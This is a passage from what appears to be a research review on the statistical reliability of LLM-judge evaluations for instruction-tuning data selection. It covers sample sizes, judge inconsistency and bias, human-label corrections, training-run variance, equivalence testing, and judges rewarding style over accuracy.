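Detecting a true win rate of 55% (d = 0.05) therefore takes about 780 prompts. A study with 300 prompts would miss it nearly 60% of the time. These figures are approximate, since AlpacaEval averages the judge's probabilities, which vary less than yes-or-no votes and so give somewhat smaller standard errors.

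Comparisons on very few prompts provide little evidence. The MIWV experiments used about 40 AlpacaEval prompts, so the 11.75-point gap they found between models trained on selected data and on the full pool is at most about 1.5 standard errors.

Diddee and Ippolito found that DEITA's lead shrank by nearly 15% between budgets of 5,000 and 10,000, but this finding is also uncertain. Even a 20-point lead would have shrunk by only 3 points, while the standard error of a change between two win rates on 300 prompts is nearly 4. DEITA's wins on all four pools are stronger evidence than any single win rate, but every comparison used the same 300 prompts. If those prompts happened to suit DEITA, they raised all of its win rates.

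### Unstable verdicts

In September 2026, Ayyagari reported how often LLM judges' verdicts changed between repeated runs. Four judges evaluated the same answers from ten models ten times. Each judge's version was fixed and its temperature was zero, which should make its output most repeatable. Any change in a verdict therefore came from the judge or the servers running it. The table shows how likely two runs were to give different verdicts on the same pair of answers, along with each judge's average MT-Bench grade.

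| Judge | Changed verdicts, Arena-Hard | Changed verdicts, AlpacaEval 2 | Average MT-Bench grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 9.58 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 7.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 8.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 7.64 |

Gemini, the main judge, gave the same verdict in all ten runs for about 87% of the comparisons. On the rest, a given pair of runs disagreed around 40% of the time.

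This inconsistency has little effect on an overall win rate. If two runs disagree with probability f, the inconsistency adds about f/2 to the variance of a single verdict. The total variance near a 50% win rate is 0.25, so Gemini's inconsistency accounts for about a tenth of it. On Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, a perfectly repeatable judge would lower the standard error only from 2.2 to 2.1 points.

Gemini put the same models in its top one, top three and top five in every run. Sonnet 4.5's rankings were less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs.

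A model's rank may depend on which prompts the test happens to include. To test this, Ayyagari simulated new test sets by drawing prompts at random from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and counted how often each of the ten models stayed ahead of the one ranked just below it. With Gemini as the judge, six of the nine neighboring pairs on Arena-Hard and four of the nine on AlpacaEval 2 kept their order in fewer than 95% of the simulated tests. These counts stayed the same when Ayyagari averaged the judge's ten verdicts on each prompt, so the limited number of prompts was the main cause.

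The ten models ranged from the lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to Claude Opus 4.5. Two copies of one base model, each trained on 10,000 examples from the same pool, are probably closer in quality and harder to rank.

As a judge, Gemini gave MT-Bench answers an average of 9.58 out of 10, which left excellent answers almost no room to score above good ones. Zheng and colleagues warned in 2023 that grading answers one at a time might miss subtle differences between two models. The judges' averages for the same answers also differed by almost two points. Ayyagari considers gaps below 0.2 points on MT-Bench or 3 points on Arena-Hard too small to support a claim, at least among these ten models.

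Changing the judge altered the rankings more than rerunning the same judge. Gemini and the two Sonnet judges ranked 18% to 29% of model pairs in opposite orders on Arena-Hard, though a length limit that cut off about 13% of the answers may explain part of this. On AlpacaEval 2, the judges disagreed on fewer than 7% of pairs. Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that people would expect, such as a developer's larger model beating its smaller one. Twelve held in all ten Gemini runs, but only eight held in every run of every judge.

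### Wrong verdicts

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong. One that always chose the longer answer would never change a verdict.

Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80% of the time, whichever model wrote it. If model A gives the better answer on 55% of prompts, the judge chooses A on 80% of those prompts and, by mistake, on 20% of the others:

0.55 × 0.80 + 0.45 × 0.20 = 0.53

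The judge's mistakes pull the win rate toward 50%. Detecting the remaining 3-point lead takes about 2,200 prompts instead of 780. In general, a judge with accuracy a multiplies the true lead by 2a − 1. The table shows the smallest true win rate that a test has an 80% chance of detecting.

| Prompts | Standard error, points | Judge always right | Judge right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 | 58.1% | 63.5% |
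| 500 (Arena-Hard) | 2.2 | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| 805 (AlpacaEval) | 1.8 | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| 2,200 | 1.1 | 53.0% | 55.0% |

An accuracy of 80% is close to the agreement that Zheng and colleagues found between GPT-4 and people, but it may be too optimistic for answers of similar quality. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked LLM judges to compare six answers to each of 650 questions, showing every pair in both orders. In the harder version of the test, a single model wrote all six answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, the strongest judges, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Judges in general were about 200% more inconsistent when the answers were close in quality. People also gave inconsistent preferences on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

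A comparison between selected and random subsets resembles this harder version, because both answers come from the same base model after slightly different training. Judging every pair in both orders cancels a simple preference for the first or second answer, but it doesn't make the judge better at recognizing quality.

Mistakes that favor one model are more damaging than evenly balanced ones, because adding prompts doesn't reduce them. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the general relationship. Let θ be the true win rate of model A over model B, q₁ the judge's accuracy when A's answer is better, and q₀ its accuracy when B's is better. The measured win rate is

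p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Suppose the two models are equally good, but A writes in a style that the judge likes, so that q₁ is 0.85 and q₀ is 0.75. The judge is still right 80% of the time overall, but A now wins 55% of the comparisons instead of 50%. With a few thousand prompts, this false lead would be highly significant.

A simple check is to give the judge two identical answers and see whether it calls a tie. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, found that two Qwen judges passed on all 102 pairs with both a neutral prompt and a stricter one. When the answers differed, the judges chose the better one 82% and 87% of the time with the neutral prompt, but only 59% and 79% with the stricter one. Passing this check doesn't show that a judge can recognize real differences, because a judge that called every comparison a tie would also pass.

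### Correcting a judge with human labels

Researchers can estimate a judge's mistakes by asking people to label a random sample of the comparisons. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, from 2025, then solves the equation above for the true win rate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example, this gives (0.55 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.60 = 0.50, which recovers the tie. But dividing by 0.60 also raises the standard error on 805 prompts from 1.8 points to 2.9, before counting the uncertainty in q₀ and q₁.

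Prediction-powered inference (PPI) measures the judge's average error on the human-labeled prompts and subtracts it from the judged win rate on the remaining prompts. If the judge prefers model A on 57 of 100 labeled prompts and people prefer it on 52, the judge overstates A's win rate by 5 points, so PPI would lower a judged win rate of 55% on the remaining prompts to 50%. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that, with large samples, PPI is more precise than the correction based on q₀ and q₁.

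Correcting the bias still leaves the researcher dependent on human labels. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how much a judge adds to them when PPI weights its verdicts by their reliability. If people label m of N prompts and ρ is the correlation between their verdicts and the judge's, the labels are worth about

m / (1 − ρ²(1 − m/N))

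If a judge is right 80% of the time, its mistakes are balanced and the win rate is near 50%, ρ is 0.6. With human labels on 100 of 805 judged prompts, the combined estimate is about as precise as one from 146 human labels alone, and its standard error is still about 4 percentage points. Even with unlimited judged prompts, detecting a true win rate of 55% would take about 500 human labels, compared with 780 without the judge.

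Arawjo recommends this approach only when ρ² is at least 0.4, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 82% under the same assumptions. If the judge is poor, researchers may do better using only the human verdicts. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions under which this is true for a test of whether a model's failure rate is below a limit. They also find that having to estimate the judge's accuracy from a small sample makes real differences considerably harder to detect.

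The correction matters even when the judge agrees closely with people. In Arawjo's simulations of ratings from 1 to 5, false positives were most common when several standard measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that researchers often call "almost perfect." This may be because a small bias looks more like a real difference when the judge is less noisy.

The labels also need to be for answers from the models being compared. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested judges on biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The quantity q₀ + q₁ − 1 is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. For the judge Mistral Large, it was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. In these tests, applying one model's correction to both could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Models trained on two subsets of one pool should differ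 less than Gemma and Qwen do, but selection can change the length and style of their answers, which can change the judge's mistakes.

### Luck in training and sampling

More prompts and better judging give a more precise comparison of two particular models, but a claim about a selection method also has to hold when someone trains the models again.

The usual error bar on a benchmark score reflects only the choice of questions. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that the variation between their training runs was about twice as large as that error bar. Variation between runs also depends on the task. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports a variance of 18.22 across five fine-tuning runs on one language-understanding task, which is a standard deviation of about 4.3 points.

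If σ is the standard deviation between runs and d the true difference between two methods, the number of runs needed for each method is roughly

r = 2 × (2.8 × σ / d)²

Xia and colleagues' random draws from OpenHermes with Qwen2 had a spread (σ) of 0.8 points. At that spread, detecting a one-point difference takes about ten runs of each method. With three runs of each, the true difference would have to be about 2.5 points for an 80% chance of detection.

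Judged comparisons combine this error with the error from the prompts. Suppose that luck in training shifts the win rate between two models by a standard deviation of 3 points. On 805 prompts, the total standard error of a single comparison is

√(1.8² + 3²) = 3.5

Adding prompts cannot bring the total below 3. But training four models on selected data and four on random subsets, then comparing them in pairs on the same 805 prompts, lowers it to 2.3. Each random subset should be a separate draw from the pool.

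### Comparing answers to the same questions

When two models are compared with the same baseline on the same prompts, researchers can sometimes measure the difference between them more precisely by pairing the results they already have. Both models are likely to win on prompts where the baseline does badly. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by subtracting one model's result from the other's on each prompt, whereas treating the win rates as unrelated counts it as noise.

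For example, suppose two models each beat the baseline on half of AlpacaEval's prompts and get the same verdict on 70% of all the prompts. The standard error of the difference is 2.5 points if researchers treat the two win rates as unrelated, but 1.9 points if they pair the verdicts by prompt. When the judge compares the two models' answers directly, as in Diddee and Ippolito's experiment, the comparison is already paired.

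Pairing also helps on verifiable benchmarks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) considers models that solve about half of HumanEval's problems. Without pairing, two such models must differ by 11 points to reach statistical significance. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points. Also averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because averaging removes the randomness in which answer a model generates.

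Wang also warns against treating the spread between repeated runs as the total error. Runs on the same questions can't show how the scores would change with different questions. A study that repeats its training many times but tests the models on 80 prompts may get a precise result that applies only to those prompts.

### What it takes to show a tie

A high p-value isn't evidence that two methods are equal, here or in Xia and colleagues' significance tests. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about claims that a compressed model matches the original.

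*JudgeSense*, a 2026 study, measures how a judge's verdicts change with the wording of its prompt. An earlier version tested three judges from one company and reported no meaningful effect on factuality judgments. In the larger study, only 4 of 24 judges had effects within the range the researchers had defined as negligible. For 10 of the 24, the test was too weak to detect an effect as large as the one it had measured.

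For an equivalence test, the researcher first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. Instead of assuming no difference, as the usual test does, an equivalence test assumes that the true difference is at least as large as the margin and checks whether the data contradict this. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, from October 2026, describes the standard procedure, which uses two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

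In Xia and colleagues' results, SelectIT scored within about 0.1 points of the random average on OpenHermes with Qwen2. If single SelectIT runs vary as much as the random draws did, the 90% interval for the difference is about −2.0 to +1.8 points, which is too wide to establish equivalence within one point. With about a dozen runs of each method, the test would have an 80% chance of establishing it if the two were truly equal.

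Showing that two models are tied also takes many prompts. On 805 prompts, a measured win rate of 50.5% has a 90% interval of 47.6% to 53.4%. If the judge is perfect, this interval supports equivalence within 5 points but not within 2. The same win rate on 300 prompts doesn't support equivalence even within 5 points, because the interval reaches 55.3%.

If two models are equally good, researchers need about 860 prompts for an 80% chance of showing that they are equivalent within 5 points, and about 5,400 for equivalence within 2 points. A judge that is right 80% of the time shrinks a true 5-point lead to 3 points, so researchers must apply a 3-point margin to its win rates, which raises the requirement from 860 prompts to about 2,400. These counts don't allow for random variation between training runs.

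The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the results, since almost any result counts as a tie if the margin is wide enough. *JudgeSense* acknowledges that its margin was set after results from the first judge were known. For data selection, a sensible margin is the smallest improvement that would justify scoring the pool. A developer who can score it with a small model needs a narrower margin, and therefore a larger test, than one who must run a 7-billion-parameter model over millions of examples.

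## Do LLM judges miss real differences in data quality?

LLM judges can miss small differences, but this doesn't explain most of the ties between selected and random subsets. The ties also appear on tests that need no judge, and judges score some subsets tens of points apart. A bigger problem is that judges seem to reward style and completeness more reliably than accuracy, so a selected subset may win only because it taught the model to write the way the judge prefers.

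### Ties without a judge, and large gaps with one

If LLM judges were missing real differences, those differences should show up on tests with checkable answers. Xia and colleagues used only such tests, and selection clearly beat random sampling in just 4 of 53 comparisons, although 37 were inconclusive. Studies that used both judges and checkable tests don't suggest that judges are less sensitive. In the MIG experiments on OpenHermes, all five selected subsets beat the random one on judged benchmarks, but not all did on checkable ones.

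An LLM judge distinguished between models trained on different subsets in the experiments by Ivison and colleagues, who trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples from their pool of 5.8 million. AlpacaEval win rates ranged from 2.5% for the highest-perplexity examples to 53.5% for those chosen by RDS+. With 755 test prompts, the sampling error is under two points. The 51-point gap between the best and worst methods was larger than on any of the six verifiable tests, including SQuAD (42 points), GSM8K (28) and MMLU (less than 6).

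RDS+ had an advantage because its query set for this test was 50 AlpacaEval prompts. But IFD, which uses no queries, scored 44.6. Even the two kinds of random subset differed widely, with uniform sampling scoring 15.1 and balanced sampling 29.0.

These subsets differ greatly in where their examples came from. Two subsets of a single-source pool such as Alpaca are probably much more alike, and an imperfect judge can easily miss a modest difference between them on a few hundred prompts.

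### The same models, ranked two ways

Ivison and colleagues used each method to choose one set of 326,000 examples for all tasks, then ran all seven tests on the model trained on that set. The table compares each model's AlpacaEval win rate with its average score on the six verifiable tests. It includes RDS+ with two substitute query sets and the mixture that Tülu 2's developers assembled.

| Training data | AlpacaEval | Six verifiable tests |
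|---|---|---|
| RDS+ with Arena-Hard queries | 59.4 | 48.9 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 32.2 |
| Tülu 2 mixture | 54.4 | 48.6 |
| RDS+ | 45.6 | 51.8 |
| Balanced random | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| RDS+ with WildChat queries | 39.3 | 49.2 |
| GTR embeddings | 35.7 | 50.1 |
| Uniform random | 33.9 | 46.2 |
| Middle perplexity | 20.7 | 44.7 |
| NV-Embed embeddings | 17.9 | 49.9 |
| Highest perplexity | 5.6 | 41.7 |

The two columns have a rank correlation of only 0.10, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Leaving out IFD raises the correlation to 0.39. The judge put the NV-Embed subset 25 points below balanced random sampling, although the subset's verifiable average was almost two points higher.

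In the most extreme case, IFD beat balanced random sampling by 14 points on AlpacaEval but trailed it by 71 points on SQuAD. Ivison and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval result to IFD choosing many ShareGPT examples, since training on text from GPT models raises AlpacaEval scores. The highest-perplexity rule came last on AlpacaEval. It favored FLAN, whose academic tasks often have answers of only a few words.

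SQuAD's penalty for wordy answers works in the opposite direction, and its scoring formula, F1, shows how large the penalty can be. If P is the share of the model's words that match the reference answer and R is the share of the reference answer that the model gives,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A correct two-word answer inside a 20-word sentence has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 1, which gives a score of 0.18. A model that found every right answer but always wrote such sentences would therefore score about 18 out of 100, close to the IFD model's 17.0. Ivison and colleagues had seen correct but wordy answers lose points in pilot runs, and they put three examples in the prompt to show the expected format. The 71-point gap may still be weak evidence of a difference in reading comprehension.

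IFD and balanced random sampling tied at 21.8 on GSM8K, where only the final number counts. But IFD also scored 5.8 points lower on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, where wordy phrasing is a less obvious explanation. Some of the difference the judge missed was probably a real loss of accuracy.

Results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B trained on data from the Tülu 3 pool. Choosing data to resemble Arena-Hard prompts produced the best AlpacaEval score of any training set, 84.5 against 72.4 for balanced random sampling. Yet this subset's average over all seven tests was more than seven points below that of random sampling. GSM8K rose by 2.7 points, while MMLU fell by 5.1 and BBH by 8.9. The BBH scoring program looks for the phrase "So the answer is," so answer format may account for part of that drop.

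The win rates in these experiments come from the first version of AlpacaEval, and Ivison and colleagues don't mention a correction for length. Diddee and Ippolito used length-controlled win rates and still got conflicting results across benchmarks. With 1,000 examples, DEITA did well on both AlpacaEval and IFEval, but with 10,000, no method was a clear choice because of a trade-off between the two. Results on other pairs of their four benchmarks also agreed poorly, especially with larger subsets.

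Noise can make two benchmarks seem to disagree when they measure the same ability. If a and b are the shares of the variation in each benchmark's scores that come from real differences between models, the correlation that researchers observe is about

r(observed) = r(true) × √(a × b)

If half the variation on each benchmark is noise, a perfect correlation would be measured as 0.5. Noise therefore tends to weaken a correlation without reversing it. But with only four methods and four pools, a mildly negative trend could still be due to chance.

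### What judges reward

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tested what influences a judge's verdict. They rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge gave a preference on each of five criteria as well as an overall preference. Most of the models they compared were differently tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over four judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

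| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

These correlations can't show that style determines the verdict. A judge's scores on several criteria might all reflect one general impression, and a model that writes well may also be right more often.

In a second experiment, Feuer and colleagues damaged the highest-scoring model's answers in four ways. For three versions, they told GPT-4o mini to make the answers repetitive, very short or sarcastic without changing any facts. For the fourth, they changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by saying that a condition never holds when it always does. GPT-4o mini then judged each version against the usual baseline.

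| Change to the answers | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive wording | 8% |
| One wrong fact | 13% |
| Very short | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

A model that had won half its comparisons would win about 43% of them if its answers contained the errors and 2% if they were sarcastic. These two results aren't quite comparable, since the sarcasm runs through the whole answer and the error affects only one point. Most people would also dislike a sarcastic assistant. The result for short answers matters more for data selection. The penalty for giving the same facts in fewer words was nearly five times the penalty for getting one wrong, so a selection rule that favors long responses could raise a model's win rate with these judges by training it to write more.

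The experiment doesn't separate errors that the judge detected but didn't penalize from errors it didn't detect. A stronger judge, or one with a reference answer, might catch the undetected errors, but only a change in how the judge weighs its criteria would help with the errors it already detects.

### Data that a judge ranks in reverse

Feuer and colleagues also compared whole fine-tuning datasets. For this they built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks with known answers (152,380 questions in all) and separately scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The next table shows results from ordinary instruction tuning on three datasets.

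| Dataset | Examples | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mixture | 330,000 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| UltraChat | 200,000 | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| Magpie | 450,000 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |

The Tülu 2 mixture came first on all three verifiable measures and last on Arena-Hard. Magpie, which was generated by an already tuned model, came first on Arena-Hard and last on instruction following and safety. The seven-point gap in instruction following is too large for the margins of error to explain. In this case the judge reversed the order of the two datasets, which is worse than missing the difference between them.

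Further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers widened the gap between LLM-judge scores and other benchmarks. It raised the Magpie model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0 to 40.8, while instruction following rose by 1.9 points, safety by 5.0, and world knowledge fell by 1.8.

Feuer and colleagues found that, across the datasets they tested, size predicted the verifiable scores better than curation method did. Models trained on larger datasets scored higher on all three verifiable measures, especially instruction following. Only Arena-Hard didn't follow this trend.

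They also found that the diversity of the prompts mattered. Replete Coder, a programming dataset of 2.8 million examples, gave a coding score of 5.3, while Bagel, a general mixture of 4 million, gave 18.6. The margins of error are wide but don't overlap. One exception was a math dataset of 860,000 examples, which gave a math score at least as high as Bagel's.

These results bear on the many papers that compare a small selected subset with the full pool. If extra data improves knowledge and instruction following in ways that LLM judges' scores don't reflect, those comparisons will make the small subset look better than it is. The results don't directly test selection against random sampling, because the datasets differ in authors and response sources as well as size, and no one drew subsets of equal size from a common pool.

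### Newer judges

Many of the selection results rest on judges from 2023 and 2024, such as ChatGPT and GPT-4 Turbo. Judges have since improved at least on verbosity bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 models from nine providers and found a verbosity bias below 0.011 in all of them, whereas papers from 2023 reported effects of 20% to 40%. The tests may not be directly comparable, and some judges that gave very repeatable verdicts still strongly favored an answer because of its position. Judges' rankings also shifted by up to 14 places between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one kind of question may do poorly on another.

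Newer judges still prioritize different qualities in a response. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare about 50,000 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity, detail and correctness. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed about 86% of the time on which response had more of a given attribute. Their disagreement came partly from the weight they gave each attribute. By the researchers' estimates, Gemma 3 27B gives more weight to empathy than to correctness, and Gemma 4 31B gives more to following instructions. A selection method could therefore win with one judge and lose with another, even if both judges agreed on how the answers compared on each attribute.

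Agreement was much lower on factual accuracy (64%) and on whether the final answer was correct (66%), where chance would give 50%. These figures cover only cases in which two judges had chosen different winners. If correctness strongly influences the verdict, judges who agree about it will usually choose the same winner, and those cases are excluded. The low agreement may therefore mean that correctness strongly influences judges, rather than that they are worst at assessing substance.

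Cao and colleagues also tried to correct the weights by keeping each judge's verdicts on the attributes and using existing preference labels to learn how much each attribute should count. The judges' average agreement with held-out labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. In a smaller test with four judges, 256 labels from each data source were enough for gains of about 2 to 4 points. A selection study could use the same approach to check whether a win came from accuracy or from detail and tone.

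Simply telling a judge to put accuracy first may do less. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same answers from GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini to 500 Arena-Hard prompts under eight sets of instructions. The accuracy-first instructions changed the verdict (win, loss or tie) on 27% of prompts, but rerunning the judge with unchanged instructions changed it on about 20%. The overall score moved by half a point, within the margin of error. All the prompts were about programming or math, where accuracy probably mattered most under the original instructions too, so the change might have a larger effect on open-ended requests.

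In Yorke's experiment, GPT-4.1 also became a coarser judge when it gave only its verdict, without reasoning first. The share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. That prompt also left out instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, so the lack of reasoning may not be the only cause. A study with a similarly brief judge prompt could report many more ties between two subsets than one whose judge works through the answers.

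### The case for judged scores

The main argument for LLM judges is that their scores track human preferences. Feuer and colleagues compared how several benchmarks scored eight leading models. Scores from Arena-Hard, which uses an LLM judge, had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Arena-Hard's correlations with LiveBench and HELM, two collections of tests with known answers, were only 0.51 and 0.40. But the human votes didn't follow those tests closely either, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.68. LLM judges therefore disagree with the tests partly because the tests don't measure everything people like. All of these correlations are rough because they come from only eight models. The 95% interval for the 0.81 figure runs from about 0.25 to 0.96.

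Agreement about eight leading models also doesn't guarantee agreement about two copies of one model trained on different subsets. The eight models differ in many abilities, while the two copies' answers may differ mostly in length and style.

Length control removes part of this problem. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, a log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, and 0.30 of this is due to its longer answers according to AlpacaEval's correction. The remaining 0.11 is a win rate of about 53%. Dubois and colleagues found that the correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

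The length correction may matter a good deal for data selection. IFD, AlpaGasus and the longest-response rule all did well in judged tests without it, but none of them consistently beat random sampling when Diddee and Ippolito applied it. Diddee and Ippolito also compared the methods with random subsets instead of the full pool, so the different results can't be attributed to length alone.

The correction may also remove part of a real improvement. If a subset teaches a model to include a useful example or a necessary warning, the model's answers will be longer and better, but some of that gain may be treated as length bias. The correction also doesn't adjust for headings, lists or a confident tone.

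Verifiable tests can also miss real improvements. A model might learn to explain much more clearly why bread goes stale without scoring higher on MMLU or GSM8K. Diddee and Ippolito doubt that MMLU, with its multiple-choice format, is a suitable test of instruction following. When a selected subset wins with a judge but ties on verifiable tests, as several did in the experiments by Cui and colleagues, neither kind of test can show whether the gain is a real improvement in helpfulness or just a more appealing style.

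### Few human comparisons with random subsets

Human raters could help settle this question, but studies have rarely asked them to compare models trained on selected and random subsets. Published human evaluations have mostly compared models trained on selected subsets with a model trained on the full pool. Li and colleagues made this comparison when they had three people rate their IFD models, which leaves open how much of the advantage came from the selection rule.

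*Smaller Language Models are capable of selecting Instruction-Tuning Training Data* had ten students write their own instructions and compare two Llama 2 7B models blind, one trained on a selected 5% of Alpaca and the other on all of it. The students preferred the selected-data model 58 times and the full-data model 50 times, with 42 ties. The paper reports that the selected-data model was at least as good in 66% of comparisons, but by the same count the full-data model was at least as good in 61%. The eight-vote lead could easily be due to chance, though matching the full dataset with a twentieth of the data is still useful.

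Raters showed a clearer preference in *Clustering and Ranking* (2024), which introduced CaR. Language experts compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 1,017 selected Alpaca examples with one trained on the full pool, and preferred the selected-data model in the vast majority of cases. In a separate experiment, a random subset of 1,017 examples did worse than the full pool, but the experts didn't compare it with the selected subset. The researchers suspect that their quality scorer had learned experts' preference for detailed reasoning and chose examples that contained it. If so, the scorer selected for a trait the raters already liked, which makes a win more likely whether or not the answers were more accurate.

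Recent papers haven't closed this gap. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, from April 2026, used GPT-4.1 mini to compare models trained on selected 10% subsets of a data pool with a model trained on the full pool. Diddee and Ippolito did compare selected subsets with random ones, but wrote that a comprehensive human evaluation wasn't feasible.

Having people compare the answers would take a lot of work. Graduate-level researchers took an average of 10.4 minutes per comparison when Feng and colleagues asked them to compare answers from a single model. At that pace, one person would need about 135 hours to make the 780 or so comparisons required to detect a 55% preference reliably. People also contradict themselves on about a third of difficult pairs, so each pair would need several raters. The raters would have to check facts as well as state a preference, because otherwise they too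 could prefer a fluent wrong answer.
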